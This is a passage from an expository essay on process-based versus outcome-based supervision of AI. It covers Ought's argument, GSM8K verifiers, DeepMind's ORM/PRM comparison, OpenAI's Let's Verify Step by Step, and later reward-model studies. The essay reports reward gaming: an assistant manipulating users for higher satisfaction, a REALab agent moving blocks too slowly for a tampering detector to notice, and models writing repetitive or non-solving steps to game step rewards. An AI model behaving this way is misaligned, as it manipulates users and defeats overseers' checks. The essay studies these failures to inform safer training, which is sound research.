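- **Outcome-based systems** come from "end-to-end optimization, with supervision of final results".

End-to-end optimization means adjusting all the parts of a system together to improve one final score. The essay's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human data. MuZero has separate networks for representing a position, predicting the next one and choosing a move, but training adjusted all three jointly to win more reward. Nothing required the middle network to represent the game in a way a person could follow, even though the separate networks make the system look as if it has understandable parts.

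Most tasks allow either approach. A company could build an AI adviser for business decisions in any of three ways:

- At the outcome end, it trains a system like MuZero on trades, product launches and hiring, using business returns or other long-term measures. The adviser learns to choose what looks good in hindsight.
- At the process end, the adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. The supervisor has AI tools to help examine each decision thoroughly before anyone acts on it.
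- In between, the adviser imitates decisions that people chose in advance, but uses predicted long-term results to pick among several that look about equally good.

The adviser at the process end closely resembles Christiano's Arthur. The adviser in the middle shows that results regain influence even when they are used only to break ties.

### The case for process

Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that the essay contained almost no new ideas, and gave Christiano and Uesato most of the credit for any it did contain. Their argument has four parts:

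1. **In the short term, process-based systems are more useful where nobody can measure results.** AI improves fastest on tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. The tasks that would help society to handle AI well, such as policy and safety research, mostly lack it.
2. **In the long term, they are safer.** A system that never trains on an outcome measure has no reason to game one.
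3. **Both approaches tend to lock themselves in, but outcome-based systems do so much more strongly.** Once developers have built a system one way, it is hard to move to the other.
4. **Nobody knows which approach will dominate.** Developers should therefore work on process-based training now, so that it is a realistic option if advanced systems begin to cause trouble.

The argument about lock-in starts with a system made of understandable parts. Its developers track an overall score, and they can nearly always raise it by adjusting all the parts together. Over time, these adjustments change what the parts do until no one can interpret them separately. Going back would mean giving up performance. The essay points out that image recognition and language processing both started with structured systems, then abandoned them for end-to-end training, which worked much better.

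Stuhlmüller and Byun thought a process-based system might also protect itself. One component might propose changing some internal weights because tests show that the change improves results, and another might reject the proposal because the change would leave the parts without clear roles. They admitted that this protection is narrower, since it works only within a single system and requires a fairly sharp line between parts with clear roles and parts without them. Still, they expected things to go reasonably well if most systems were largely process-based, with a little outcome-based training, when AI became transformative.

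### Would anyone keep the parts separate?

Ivan Vendrov asked in the comments why the people maintaining a system would ever install a reviewer that rejects improvements, since they would be under strong pressure to optimize for results. Another commenter replied that training on results alone risks bad behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, which maintainers would have their own reasons to worry about. That concern gives them a reason to want some insight into the system, but only a weak reason to reject every improvement that makes its parts harder to understand.

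Vendrov thought process-based systems had a better chance of winning on cost. The maker of a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or join a general vision network to a general movement network. The joined version may be much cheaper, because many products can share the expense of training each half. Cost is a more convincing reason for developers to keep parts separate, but this kind of separation does less for safety, since each half could still be an opaque network trained on results.

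His other objection directly concerns safety. He doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. He thought that knowing what outcome a system was trained for, and in what environment, would let him predict its failures better than he could predict those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. It is probably also easier to search automatically for inputs that break a trained system. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying outcomes better.

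That is reasonable advice where an outcome can be specified and tested, but Ought was mainly concerned with tasks where it cannot. The doubt about complexity is harder to dismiss, because Ought's programmers later needed known answers to discover that one of their additions to Elicit was nearly useless. A third commenter worried that people do not know the right processes to prescribe, and that fixed processes might limit what a model can come up with. The essay provides some evidence for this, since it describes a procedure for reviewing medical studies but concedes that the procedure is far from great.

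### What the new vocabulary joined

The term "process-based" combined two properties that had separate histories, and a system can have either without the other. The first is that people can understand the pieces into which a system divides its work, which comes from factored cognition. The second is that supervision does not depend on results, which comes from approval-direction.

| System | Can people understand the pieces? | Does feedback ignore the final result? |
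|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | not necessarily | yes |
| Elicit's repaired programs | yes | no, known answers showed which piece to repair |
| Summaries of whole books | yes | yes |
| MuZero | no | no |

The two properties also protect against different things. Ignoring results removes the incentive to game them, even when nobody understands how the agent thinks. Understandable pieces let a person find a fault, but if the designers keep adjusting those pieces to raise a final score, they bring the incentive back. Ought needed both properties because a supervisor who cannot look at results must be able to judge the work itself.

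Later writers did not always keep the two together. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* (2023) points out that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adopted the term with the more modest aim of not accidentally rewarding an AI for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's 2023 definition, in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, required only feedback on each step in a chain of thought, so it does not exclude feedback worked out from final answers.

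## The first verifiers and the first direct comparison on maths problems

Six months before Ought named process-based and outcome-based systems, researchers at OpenAI had trained a model to judge solutions to school maths problems, labelling each training solution only by whether its final answer was correct. In November 2022 a team at DeepMind compared a similar model with one that was trained on people's ratings of each step.

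### GSM8K and the first verifier

The language models of 2021 wrote solutions from left to right and could not go back, so a single mistake usually ruined the answer. To study this weakness, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems. Contractors wrote the problems, along with solutions in ordinary sentences. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all, but GPT-3 struggled even after fine-tuning (further training) on the human solutions. Extrapolating from the trend across model sizes, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems this way, over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.

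A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 5.2% when it had to give the answer straight away.

Instead of a bigger model, Cobbe and colleagues added a verifier:

1. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, on the human solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data, because with more training its solutions became too alike.
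2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem.
3. A program labelled each solution correct if its final answer matched the reference, and incorrect otherwise.
4. A separate model, the verifier, learned to predict that label from the problem and the solution.
5. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

The last step is now known as best-of-N selection, with N equal to 100 in this case. The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, so the verifier improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. OpenAI also gave some of the problems to a small sample of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%, compared with 55% for OpenAI's best system.

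Accuracy rose as the verifier had more solutions to choose from, up to about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Ryan Carey had raised the same worry about approval-directed agents, that a wide enough search for the highest rating will find an option that is rated too highly.

It was also unclear what the verifier had learned to judge. Some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the program labelled these correct. Yet in one example Cobbe and colleagues picked out, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with the right answer and a muddled explanation. A verifier that scored the solution after every token also eventually outperformed one that scored only the finished text, perhaps because it had to judge the reasoning along the way. But a small verifier worked well with a large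 generator, which suggested that it often relied on fairly crude cues.

GSM8K is now too easy to separate the leading models, which solved about 95% of it by early 2025. At that time, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found faults in about 5% of its questions, including one that has ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end.

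### Two judges with different labels

Jonathan Uesato and Ramana Kumar, who had worked together on decoupled approval, helped lead the 2022 comparison. Earlier researchers had mostly compared the two kinds of supervision on algorithmic tasks such as sorting lists, where a program can supply every correct step. Uesato and colleagues wanted a task in ordinary language and chose GSM8K because it came with written solutions.

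They trained two reward models, and each predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step of a solution. Only the meaning of the label differed:

$$\text{ORM score after step } t \approx P(\text{the final answer will be right}\mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t)$$

$$\text{PRM score after step } t \approx P(\text{steps } 1,\dots,t \text{ are all correct}\mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t)$$

Both the outcome reward model (ORM) and the process reward model (PRM) scored every step in this experiment, although later writers often describe an ORM as scoring only finished solutions.

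The labels can disagree in two ways. In Tyrion's mask problem, the final answer was right but a step was wrong, so that step had the outcome label "correct" and the process label "incorrect". The opposite happens when a solution starts correctly but a later mistake makes the final answer wrong. Its opening step then has the outcome label "incorrect" and the process label "correct".

A program can produce outcome labels for free. To get process labels, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. That left 9,856 step labels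 on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

The ORM trained on far more data, with 96 solutions to each problem, or roughly 680,000 in all. Because human step labels were so scarce, Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the finished ORM and adjusted it with those labels. The PRM was therefore partly trained by outcome supervision, which probably made the two models more alike than a reader would expect from their names.

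The annotators could also see the reference solution, so their labels, like Ought's repairs to Elicit, do not show whether people can find a bad step when nobody has the answer.

### Three ways to train the solver

The model that wrote the solutions had 70 billion parameters and one of two starting points. The *few-shot* version had only five worked examples of human reasoning to learn from, all in its prompt. The *imitation* version had trained on all the human solutions in GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues counted imitation as process supervision because the human solutions show every step.

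From either start, the model could improve by generating many attempts, keeping the best and training on them, for up to five rounds. The three routes differed in what they kept:

| Route | What the model generated | What training kept |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer | 96 whole solutions | solutions with the right final number |
| ORM | 96 whole solutions | the solution with the highest ORM score |
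| PRM | 96 candidates for the next step, repeated for up to 15 steps | the candidate with the highest PRM score at each step |

At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Without a reward model, the system took the most common final answer. With one, it weighted each solution by its score, chose the final answer with the largest total weight, and returned the highest-scoring solution that gave that answer.

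### What the comparison found

The trace error rate is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Two raters checked 200 correct-answer solutions from each system. The main figure is the average of their verdicts. The lower end of the range counts a solution as faulty only if both raters rejected it, and the upper end counts it if either did.

| Training | How the system chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
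|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, then final-answer | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation, then final-answer | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Few-shot, then final-answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Few-shot, then ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
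| Imitation, then ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The kind of supervision made little difference to final-answer accuracy. Imitation got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and few-shot training on final answers got 23.5% wrong. When an ORM chose the solution, these error rates fell to 14.8% and 16.6%. Outcome supervision also required much less human-written text, since a final answer is one to four tokens long and a human solution runs to hundreds. On harder problems from another collection, every system failed 60% to 70% of the time, with no clear pattern by type of supervision.

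Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, later gave a theoretical reason to expect similar accuracy. They proved that an agent can learn from total rewards as efficiently as from rewards for each step, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The proof requires that the training data cover the relevant states and actions well and that the total be the sum of the true step rewards. A check on the final number violates the second condition whenever a bad step leaves that number unchanged, so the theorem gives no reason to expect similar trace error.

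Trace error did depend on the supervision, at 19.8% after few-shot training on final answers and 11.4% after imitation. One solution with a trace error was for a problem about Julia, whose leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. The model wrote that the boat took on 0.2 litres every ten feet and 1.6 litres in all, but then gave the correct final answer, 16.

The best systems brought trace error down to between 3.4% and 3.8%, a difference of less than one solution in 200, which is too small to rank them. The two raters never both rejected the same solution from the system with the lowest average. They agreed on 87% of solutions, but they would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were sound. They scored only 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.915 on the training data, where they had to locate the first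 mistake.

People seem to find it hardest to agree about trace errors, the mistakes that a check on answers misses. Uesato and colleagues think this is because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains an obvious mistake, while a fault behind a right answer can be subtle. Raters marked one sound solution as faulty, apparently because it had a blank line before the answer.

The system could also use reward models to decide when not to answer. The imitation model's final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7% when it declined to answer the 30% of questions on which the PRM was least confident. This was about a fivefold reduction, compared with a threefold one for the few-shot model trained on final answers. The difference may be because sounder steps give the reward model better evidence of whether an answer is right.

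A small later experiment found almost the opposite pattern. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. The model answered 63.7% of problems correctly when rewarded for steps and 53.8% when rewarded for final answers. But on 45 problems examined more closely, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically sound, against 40% for the answer-trained model, a difference of about eight solutions. The step reward was crude, since a program only checked whether the numbers in each step matched those in the reference solution. The step-trained model learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of matching numbers and contradictions. We can't infer much from this about human judgments of steps, but it shows that a reward given at every step can fail to measure whether the reasoning makes sense.

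### Why the outcome model learned to judge steps

Uesato and colleagues' most surprising result was that the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels more often than the outcome labels it was trained to predict. On solutions it had not trained on, its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels 77% of the time.

Part of this gap is expected. When a solution starts well and fails later, the outcome label for its opening step is "incorrect". But the ORM's input at that point contains only a sound step, so it predicts "correct", which matches the human annotator's label.

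That cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern was similar on the last step alone, where there are no later steps to predict. On that step, the outcome label and the human label differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, and the ORM's predictions still agreed more with the human labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing sound steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer.

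This would also explain why training against the ORM worked better than training on final answers, even though the ORM only approximates a check on final answers. Few-shot training against the ORM gave 5.5% trace error and 13.8% final-answer error, compared with 12.4% and 16.6% for few-shot training on final answers, with the same kind of ORM choosing the solutions in both cases. The exact check rewards any solution that reaches the right number, whereas the ORM seems to have given higher scores to solutions whose reasoning looked sound.

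Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. The second option matters because the system with 5.5% trace error had learned from no step labels and no human reasoning beyond the five worked examples. Outcome labels had brought it most of the way to low trace error, though nobody designed them to do that.

### Is mathematics a special case?

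Uesato and colleagues cautioned that this might not happen outside maths. In a maths problem a bad step usually spoils the answer, so training a model to get right answers also discourages bad steps. In other work, bad behaviour may produce the good result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users could get higher satisfaction scores than one that doesn't.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a calculation that makes the condition exact. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's solutions to some problem are soundly reasoned. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and unsound reasoning does so with probability $\beta$. Training rewards only right answers, and strengthens or weakens each solution according to how its reward compares with the average.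 On average, the push that each kind of solution receives is

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the rewards vary. As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training favours sound reasoning even though nobody looks at it. Wen and colleagues assume that this holds. If it fails, as it might for the manipulative assistant, both signs flip and the same training favours the bad process.

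GSM8K may be a special case even within maths. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts check solutions by a dozen models to problems from four collections. These are the shares of solutions with right answers that contained a wrong step:

| Collection | Level | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 18.8% |
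| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

A right answer was good evidence of sound reasoning on GSM8K, but no better than chance on the hardest collection. Although newer models surely make fewer mistakes on these problems, the trend suggests that Uesato and colleagues ran their comparison on a dataset where outcome labels were unusually informative about whether the steps were correct.

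Outcome labels can still teach a model to check harder maths. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model examine a solution in writing, label each step, and then predict whether the final answer was right, but they rewarded only that last prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions with no step labels, one small model's score for finding the first mistake on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. On a similar test about software agents, the same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two tests use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a prediction from the paper's theory that outcome training should improve step-checking less where the steps do not largely determine the result.

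*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a PRM was better than an ORM of the same type in maths, but that the two were about equally good at picking right answers over 14 subjects, including law and medicine. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the length of the solutions and to noise in the step labels, which another language model had produced. The usual rule counts every step after the first mistake as wrong. That did little harm with GSM8K's short solutions, but it penalizes a model that corrects its own mistake.

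The result shows that step labels need not help a system find right answers in other subjects. It does not contradict the warning of Uesato and colleagues, which was about tasks where a system can do well on the measured outcome without behaving as desired. The questions here were multiple-choice with known answers, and manipulating a reader's preferences could not change those answers.

### Each step as its own episode

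In the PRM route, Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode, a feature that later work often dropped. The system kept the candidate with the highest PRM score out of the 96, then moved on to the next step, and later results could not change that choice.

This is the myopic rule of approval-direction, with the PRM in place of the overseer. The annotation rule added a little foresight, because a step counted as a mistake if it made the right answer unreachable.

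*Stop Summation* (2025) describes what can go wrong when training adds up step scores. The PRM gave high scores to steps in which the model was thinking about the problem, so the model learned to write only such steps and never solved anything. The paper proposes crediting each step with the lowest score from that point on. This stops a model from gaining reward by adding steps, but the credit for a step still depends on later steps, so the steps are not separate episodes as they were in 2022. Palandye and colleagues also dropped separate episodes, giving each solution a single reward for its share of matching steps.

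On GSM8K, treating steps separately made little difference to accuracy. The imitation model had a final-answer error of 12.9% after PRM training and 12.7% after ORM training. With only one solution per problem, the gap was larger, at 34.4% against 31.2%. Choosing step by step at test time was also slightly worse than choosing among finished solutions. In some problems all 96 candidates for a step contained the same mistake, whereas whole solutions varied more because small differences in early steps led to different continuations.

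Uesato and colleagues reported the separate episodes as a detail of the method and did not test whether they improved safety. These results would have given someone who cared only about accuracy little reason to keep them.

### When to use which, and the argument about tampering

Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb depends on whether a reliable and complete measure exists. When someone can quickly check a maths answer, final-answer error is nearly such a measure, so outcome feedback is enough. But when a system answers factual questions, users may be unable to rely on even a correct answer without seeing the sources that led to it.

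Process feedback also limits the system to steps that its judges can understand. Uesato and colleagues saw this as both a benefit and a drawback. It selects for reasoning that people can follow, but for process feedback to compete with outcome-based training in general, people would have to understand much more than they do now. To help with this, Uesato and colleagues suggested amplification, help from experts and better training for annotators. Their own annotators had an easier task because they were judging grade-school arithmetic and could see the reference solution.

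Their other reason for preferring process feedback was that it removes the reward for tampering, as in their example of the assistant that nudges its users. They called decoupled approval a particularly pure version of this idea.

Uesato and colleagues objected that the obvious alternative, keeping the outcome measure and penalizing tampering, works only when people can detect the tampering. Nobody has a good way to tell whether a system has shifted its users' preferences, and many harmless-looking decisions may add up to a large effect. Developers might fix the most visible cases and leave the cause in place. In the earlier REALab experiments, an agent that was penalized for tampering learned to move the blocks too slowly for the detector to notice.

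The argument requires raters to judge the steps themselves. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that someone who rates individual steps may instead defer to how they turned out. The feedback then looks like process supervision, but it restores the incentive to influence the outcome.

GSM8K could not test any of this, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset was too limited for some safety problems. Their experiments measured whether a model's answers were right and its steps sound. The case against tampering still rested on the earlier theory and the simulated room with the blocks.

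## Let's Verify Step by Step and large-scale human step labels

Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 human step labels, and their problems were so easy that a right answer nearly always meant sound reasoning. In May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems, a stronger model and about 80 times as many labels. This time, the process reward model (PRM) picked solutions with the right final answer clearly more often than the outcome reward model (ORM) did.

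The problems came from MATH, a collection drawn from high-school mathematics competitions. Most have a short final answer that a program can check.

### One solver and two judges

A single fixed model, the generator, wrote all the solutions in the main experiment. It was GPT-4 before any training on human preferences, with some extra training on mathematical text. To make it write one step per line, the researchers had it solve some problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and trained it on those once. They wanted to teach it only the format, not new skills.

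"Let's Verify Step by Step" did not train the generator on the scores of either reward model, and left that for later work. The experiment therefore compares how well the two reward models pick solutions. Each model ranked many solutions to the same problem, and a program checked the final answer of the solution it ranked highest.

### Labelling 800,000 steps

In one of the labelled problems, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The generator used $x$ for the numerator, wrote $x/(3x-7)=2/5$, and after two more lines reached $5x=6x-14$. People labelled every line as positive, negative or neutral. The next line would be positive if it were $x=14$, negative if it were $x=7$, and neutral if it only repeated the equation.

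Under the labelling rules, a neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate at that point, and contain only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress. Everything else was negative, including a true statement that the labeller could not easily check. The labels therefore recorded both whether a step was right and whether a person could easily check it.

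The instructions also let labellers give the top label to a sensible attempt that later led nowhere, because the researchers wanted the model to learn to recover from such attempts. This is close to approval in Christiano's sense, since the labeller judges the step on its apparent merits rather than its outcome.

Labelling had two phases. In the first, which produced about 40,000 labels, labellers rated several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress. In the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

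Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because both methods show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one. It also keeps the labelling work similar for both methods in subjects without checkable answers, where a person has to look for a mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is right.

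Before joining the second phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The researchers collected over a million labels, then removed those from quality checks and unfinished work. The resulting public dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because 4,500 of those problems came from MATH's test set, the researchers tested only on the remaining 500 test problems.

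### Turning step scores into one score

The PRM estimates, for each step, the probability $p_t$ that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities:

$$\text{score}=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_T$$

The product estimates the probability that every step is correct. Uesato and colleagues had trained their PRM to predict that quantity directly.

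| Step scores | Product | Lowest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Four steps at 0.99, one at 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the second row, one doubtful step halves the score of a solution whose average step score would still look respectable. That suits mathematics, where one bad step can ruin everything after it. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that a long solution with no particular weakness scores slightly below a short one that probably contains a mistake, because every extra step lowers the score.

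The researchers also tried using the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores, and counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the 500 test problems, a difference of four problems. The product with neutral steps counted as positive scored highest, so they used it throughout.

### Picking one solution out of 1,860

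The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem. Majority voting on the final answer served as a baseline.

| How the system chose | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The PRM performed best at every number of solutions Lightman and colleagues tried, and its lead grew as the number rose. A larger pool gives a reward model more chances to find a rare correct solution, but also more chances to pick a convincing wrong one. In one hand-picked success, the generator correctly simplified $\tan 100^\circ+4\sin 100^\circ$ about once in a thousand attempts, and the PRM still ranked a correct solution first.

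On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions increased, while the PRM held steady. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had also gotten worse with more solutions.

The PRM could also accept incorrect reasoning. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways to swap a matching colour among 30 possibilities and answered 1/6, and the PRM accepted the miscount. The correct answer is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so ten of the 30 possibilities work.

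Lightman and colleagues did not consider this comparison a fair test of the two kinds of supervision, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, over ten times as many as the PRM. The PRM's solutions were mostly wrong but convincing ones that the researchers had selected. An ORM trained on those alone would have had very few correct answers to learn from, and mixing them with random solutions did not improve it. Some of the ORM's labels were also wrong, because checking the final answer misses errors in the reasoning.

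### The same solutions with different labels

To separate these effects, the researchers needed far more labels than they could buy from people. They used the large PRM as a substitute for the human labellers and trained much smaller models, built with about 200 times less computation. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and three series of reward models trained on identical solutions with different labels:

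- **Step labels from the large PRM**, up to the first step it considered wrong.
- **Solution labels from the large PRM**, which marked a solution as correct only if it accepted every step.
- **Solution labels from the final answer**, as in ordinary outcome supervision.

The models trained on step labels chose right answers most often at every amount of training data. Of the two kinds of solution label, those from the large PRM worked better than those from the answer check, presumably because they did not reward solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

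The comparison between the first two series is the most informative in the paper because the same judge assessed the same solutions, and the only difference was whether the student model was told where the first mistake was. Lightman and colleagues explain the benefit as easier *credit assignment*, or working out which part of a solution is at fault. On hard problems nearly every solution contains an error somewhere, so the student learns little from being told that another solution is wrong, and much more from being told that the first mistake is in step seven.

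However, the labels in this experiment came from a model trained to judge steps. Such labels may be easier for a student model to imitate than people's less regular judgments, so the gap might not be the same size with human labels.

### Which solutions people should label

Most wrong solutions contain obvious mistakes, and labelling them gives a good PRM no new information. The OpenAI team therefore asked people to label solutions that the current PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The team retrained the PRM with the new labels and repeated this over ten rounds. This method is called *active learning*, which means choosing training examples for their expected usefulness.

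The researchers used the small models to measure the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. They trained a selector model on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. The most convincing solutions with wrong answers made up 80% of those they labelled, and the most convincing of the rest made up the other 20%. They compared the slopes of the two trend lines and estimated that each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The largest set fell a little below the trend, possibly because it contained a fifth of the available solutions. Retraining the selector during the process, as the team had done with the human labels, made training unstable and did not improve the results.

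With solutions selected this way, only 14.2% of those in PRM800K end correctly. Yet 73.1% of the steps are correct, because a wrong solution usually has several good steps before its first bad one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that training on such data makes PRMs accept plausible mistakes too often. One PRM they tested recognized 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues had noticed a slight bias of this kind in their large PRM. When they used it to label data for the small models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM put the chance of a mistake above just 20%.

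Generosity limits how much a wider search can help. Suppose a judge simply passes or fails each solution, and the system returns any solution that passed. If a fraction $p$ of solutions is right and the judge passes all of those along with a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, Agrawal and colleagues show that the chance of returning a right solution approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as the number of samples grows. With $p=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.2$ this is 36%, however many solutions the generator writes. A judge that makes the opposite error, and fails many right solutions but no wrong ones, gets to 100% in the end. The PRM of 2023 gave graded scores, so the formula does not apply to it directly. Still, it shows why mistakes like the one about the coloured balls cost more than excessive strictness.

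### Fresh exam questions

GPT-4 might have seen some MATH problems during training, since people discuss them online. The researchers removed the ones they found from their own mathematical training text but could not rule out rephrased copies. They also tested the reward models on American exams that appeared after GPT-4's training data was collected, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
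|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest in every row, including two sciences in which nobody had labelled any steps for it. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and beat it overall only because of the competition problems, which most resemble MATH. Each exam has only 45 to 84 questions, so the individual scores are imprecise. But the PRM answered about 21 more questions correctly than the ORM overall, and memorized problems cannot explain that difference.

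### Why the earlier comparison came out even

Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference in final-answer accuracy between process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the amount of supervision. In their small-scale experiment, a model trained with few step labels performed about as well as one trained with many outcome labels, and the 2022 comparison had also used few step labels and many outcome labels. Process supervision did better only with more step labels. They did not think GPT-4's strength explained the different results, because process supervision had the same advantage in the small models.

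This is plausible, but neither team tested it on GSM8K, where the earlier result came from. The difficulty of the problems could explain the difference just as well, because solutions with right answers contain wrong steps more often on MATH than on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues suspected that MATH exaggerates this weakness of outcome supervision. They therefore preferred to compare step labels with the large PRM's solution labels, and step labels did better in that comparison too.

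A later paper, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), compared PRMs of the same size trained on PRM800K's human labels and on machine-generated labels. The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding the first mistake in a solution, scoring 56.5 out of 100 against 46.5 for the next best, which had over three times as much training data. But when it chose among eight solutions, it picked the right answer 64.9% of the time, averaged over seven sets of problems, while majority voting reached 66.2%. Most of the PRMs trained on machine labels also chose slightly better than it did, although they were worse at finding mistakes.

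Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the test. It scores only final answers, so it favors a lenient PRM, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, over a strict one, which rejects them. Voting was also hard to beat because their solver was far better at MATH than the 2023 solver. Voting already got 87.1% of the problems right, and a perfect choice among the eight solutions would have got 92.0%.

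### What a right answer leaves out

Lightman and colleagues used the same test. Their 78.2% is the share of problems for which the chosen solution ended in the right answer. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they did not report how many of those solutions contained a trace error.

Later studies suggest that selecting solutions with a reward model does not eliminate reasoning errors. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions that reached the right answer, including some to problems from the same 500-problem test set. As the system generated more solutions, right answers and soundly reasoned right answers both became more common, but the gap between them remained. The same happened whether a reward model chose among finished solutions or a PRM guided the search step by step.

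In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Anthropic's Claude judged that 26% of one model's right-answer solutions contained flawed reasoning. Discarding the half that a PRM rated lowest removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the PRM was only somewhat better than chance at identifying flawed reasoning.

### The negative alignment tax

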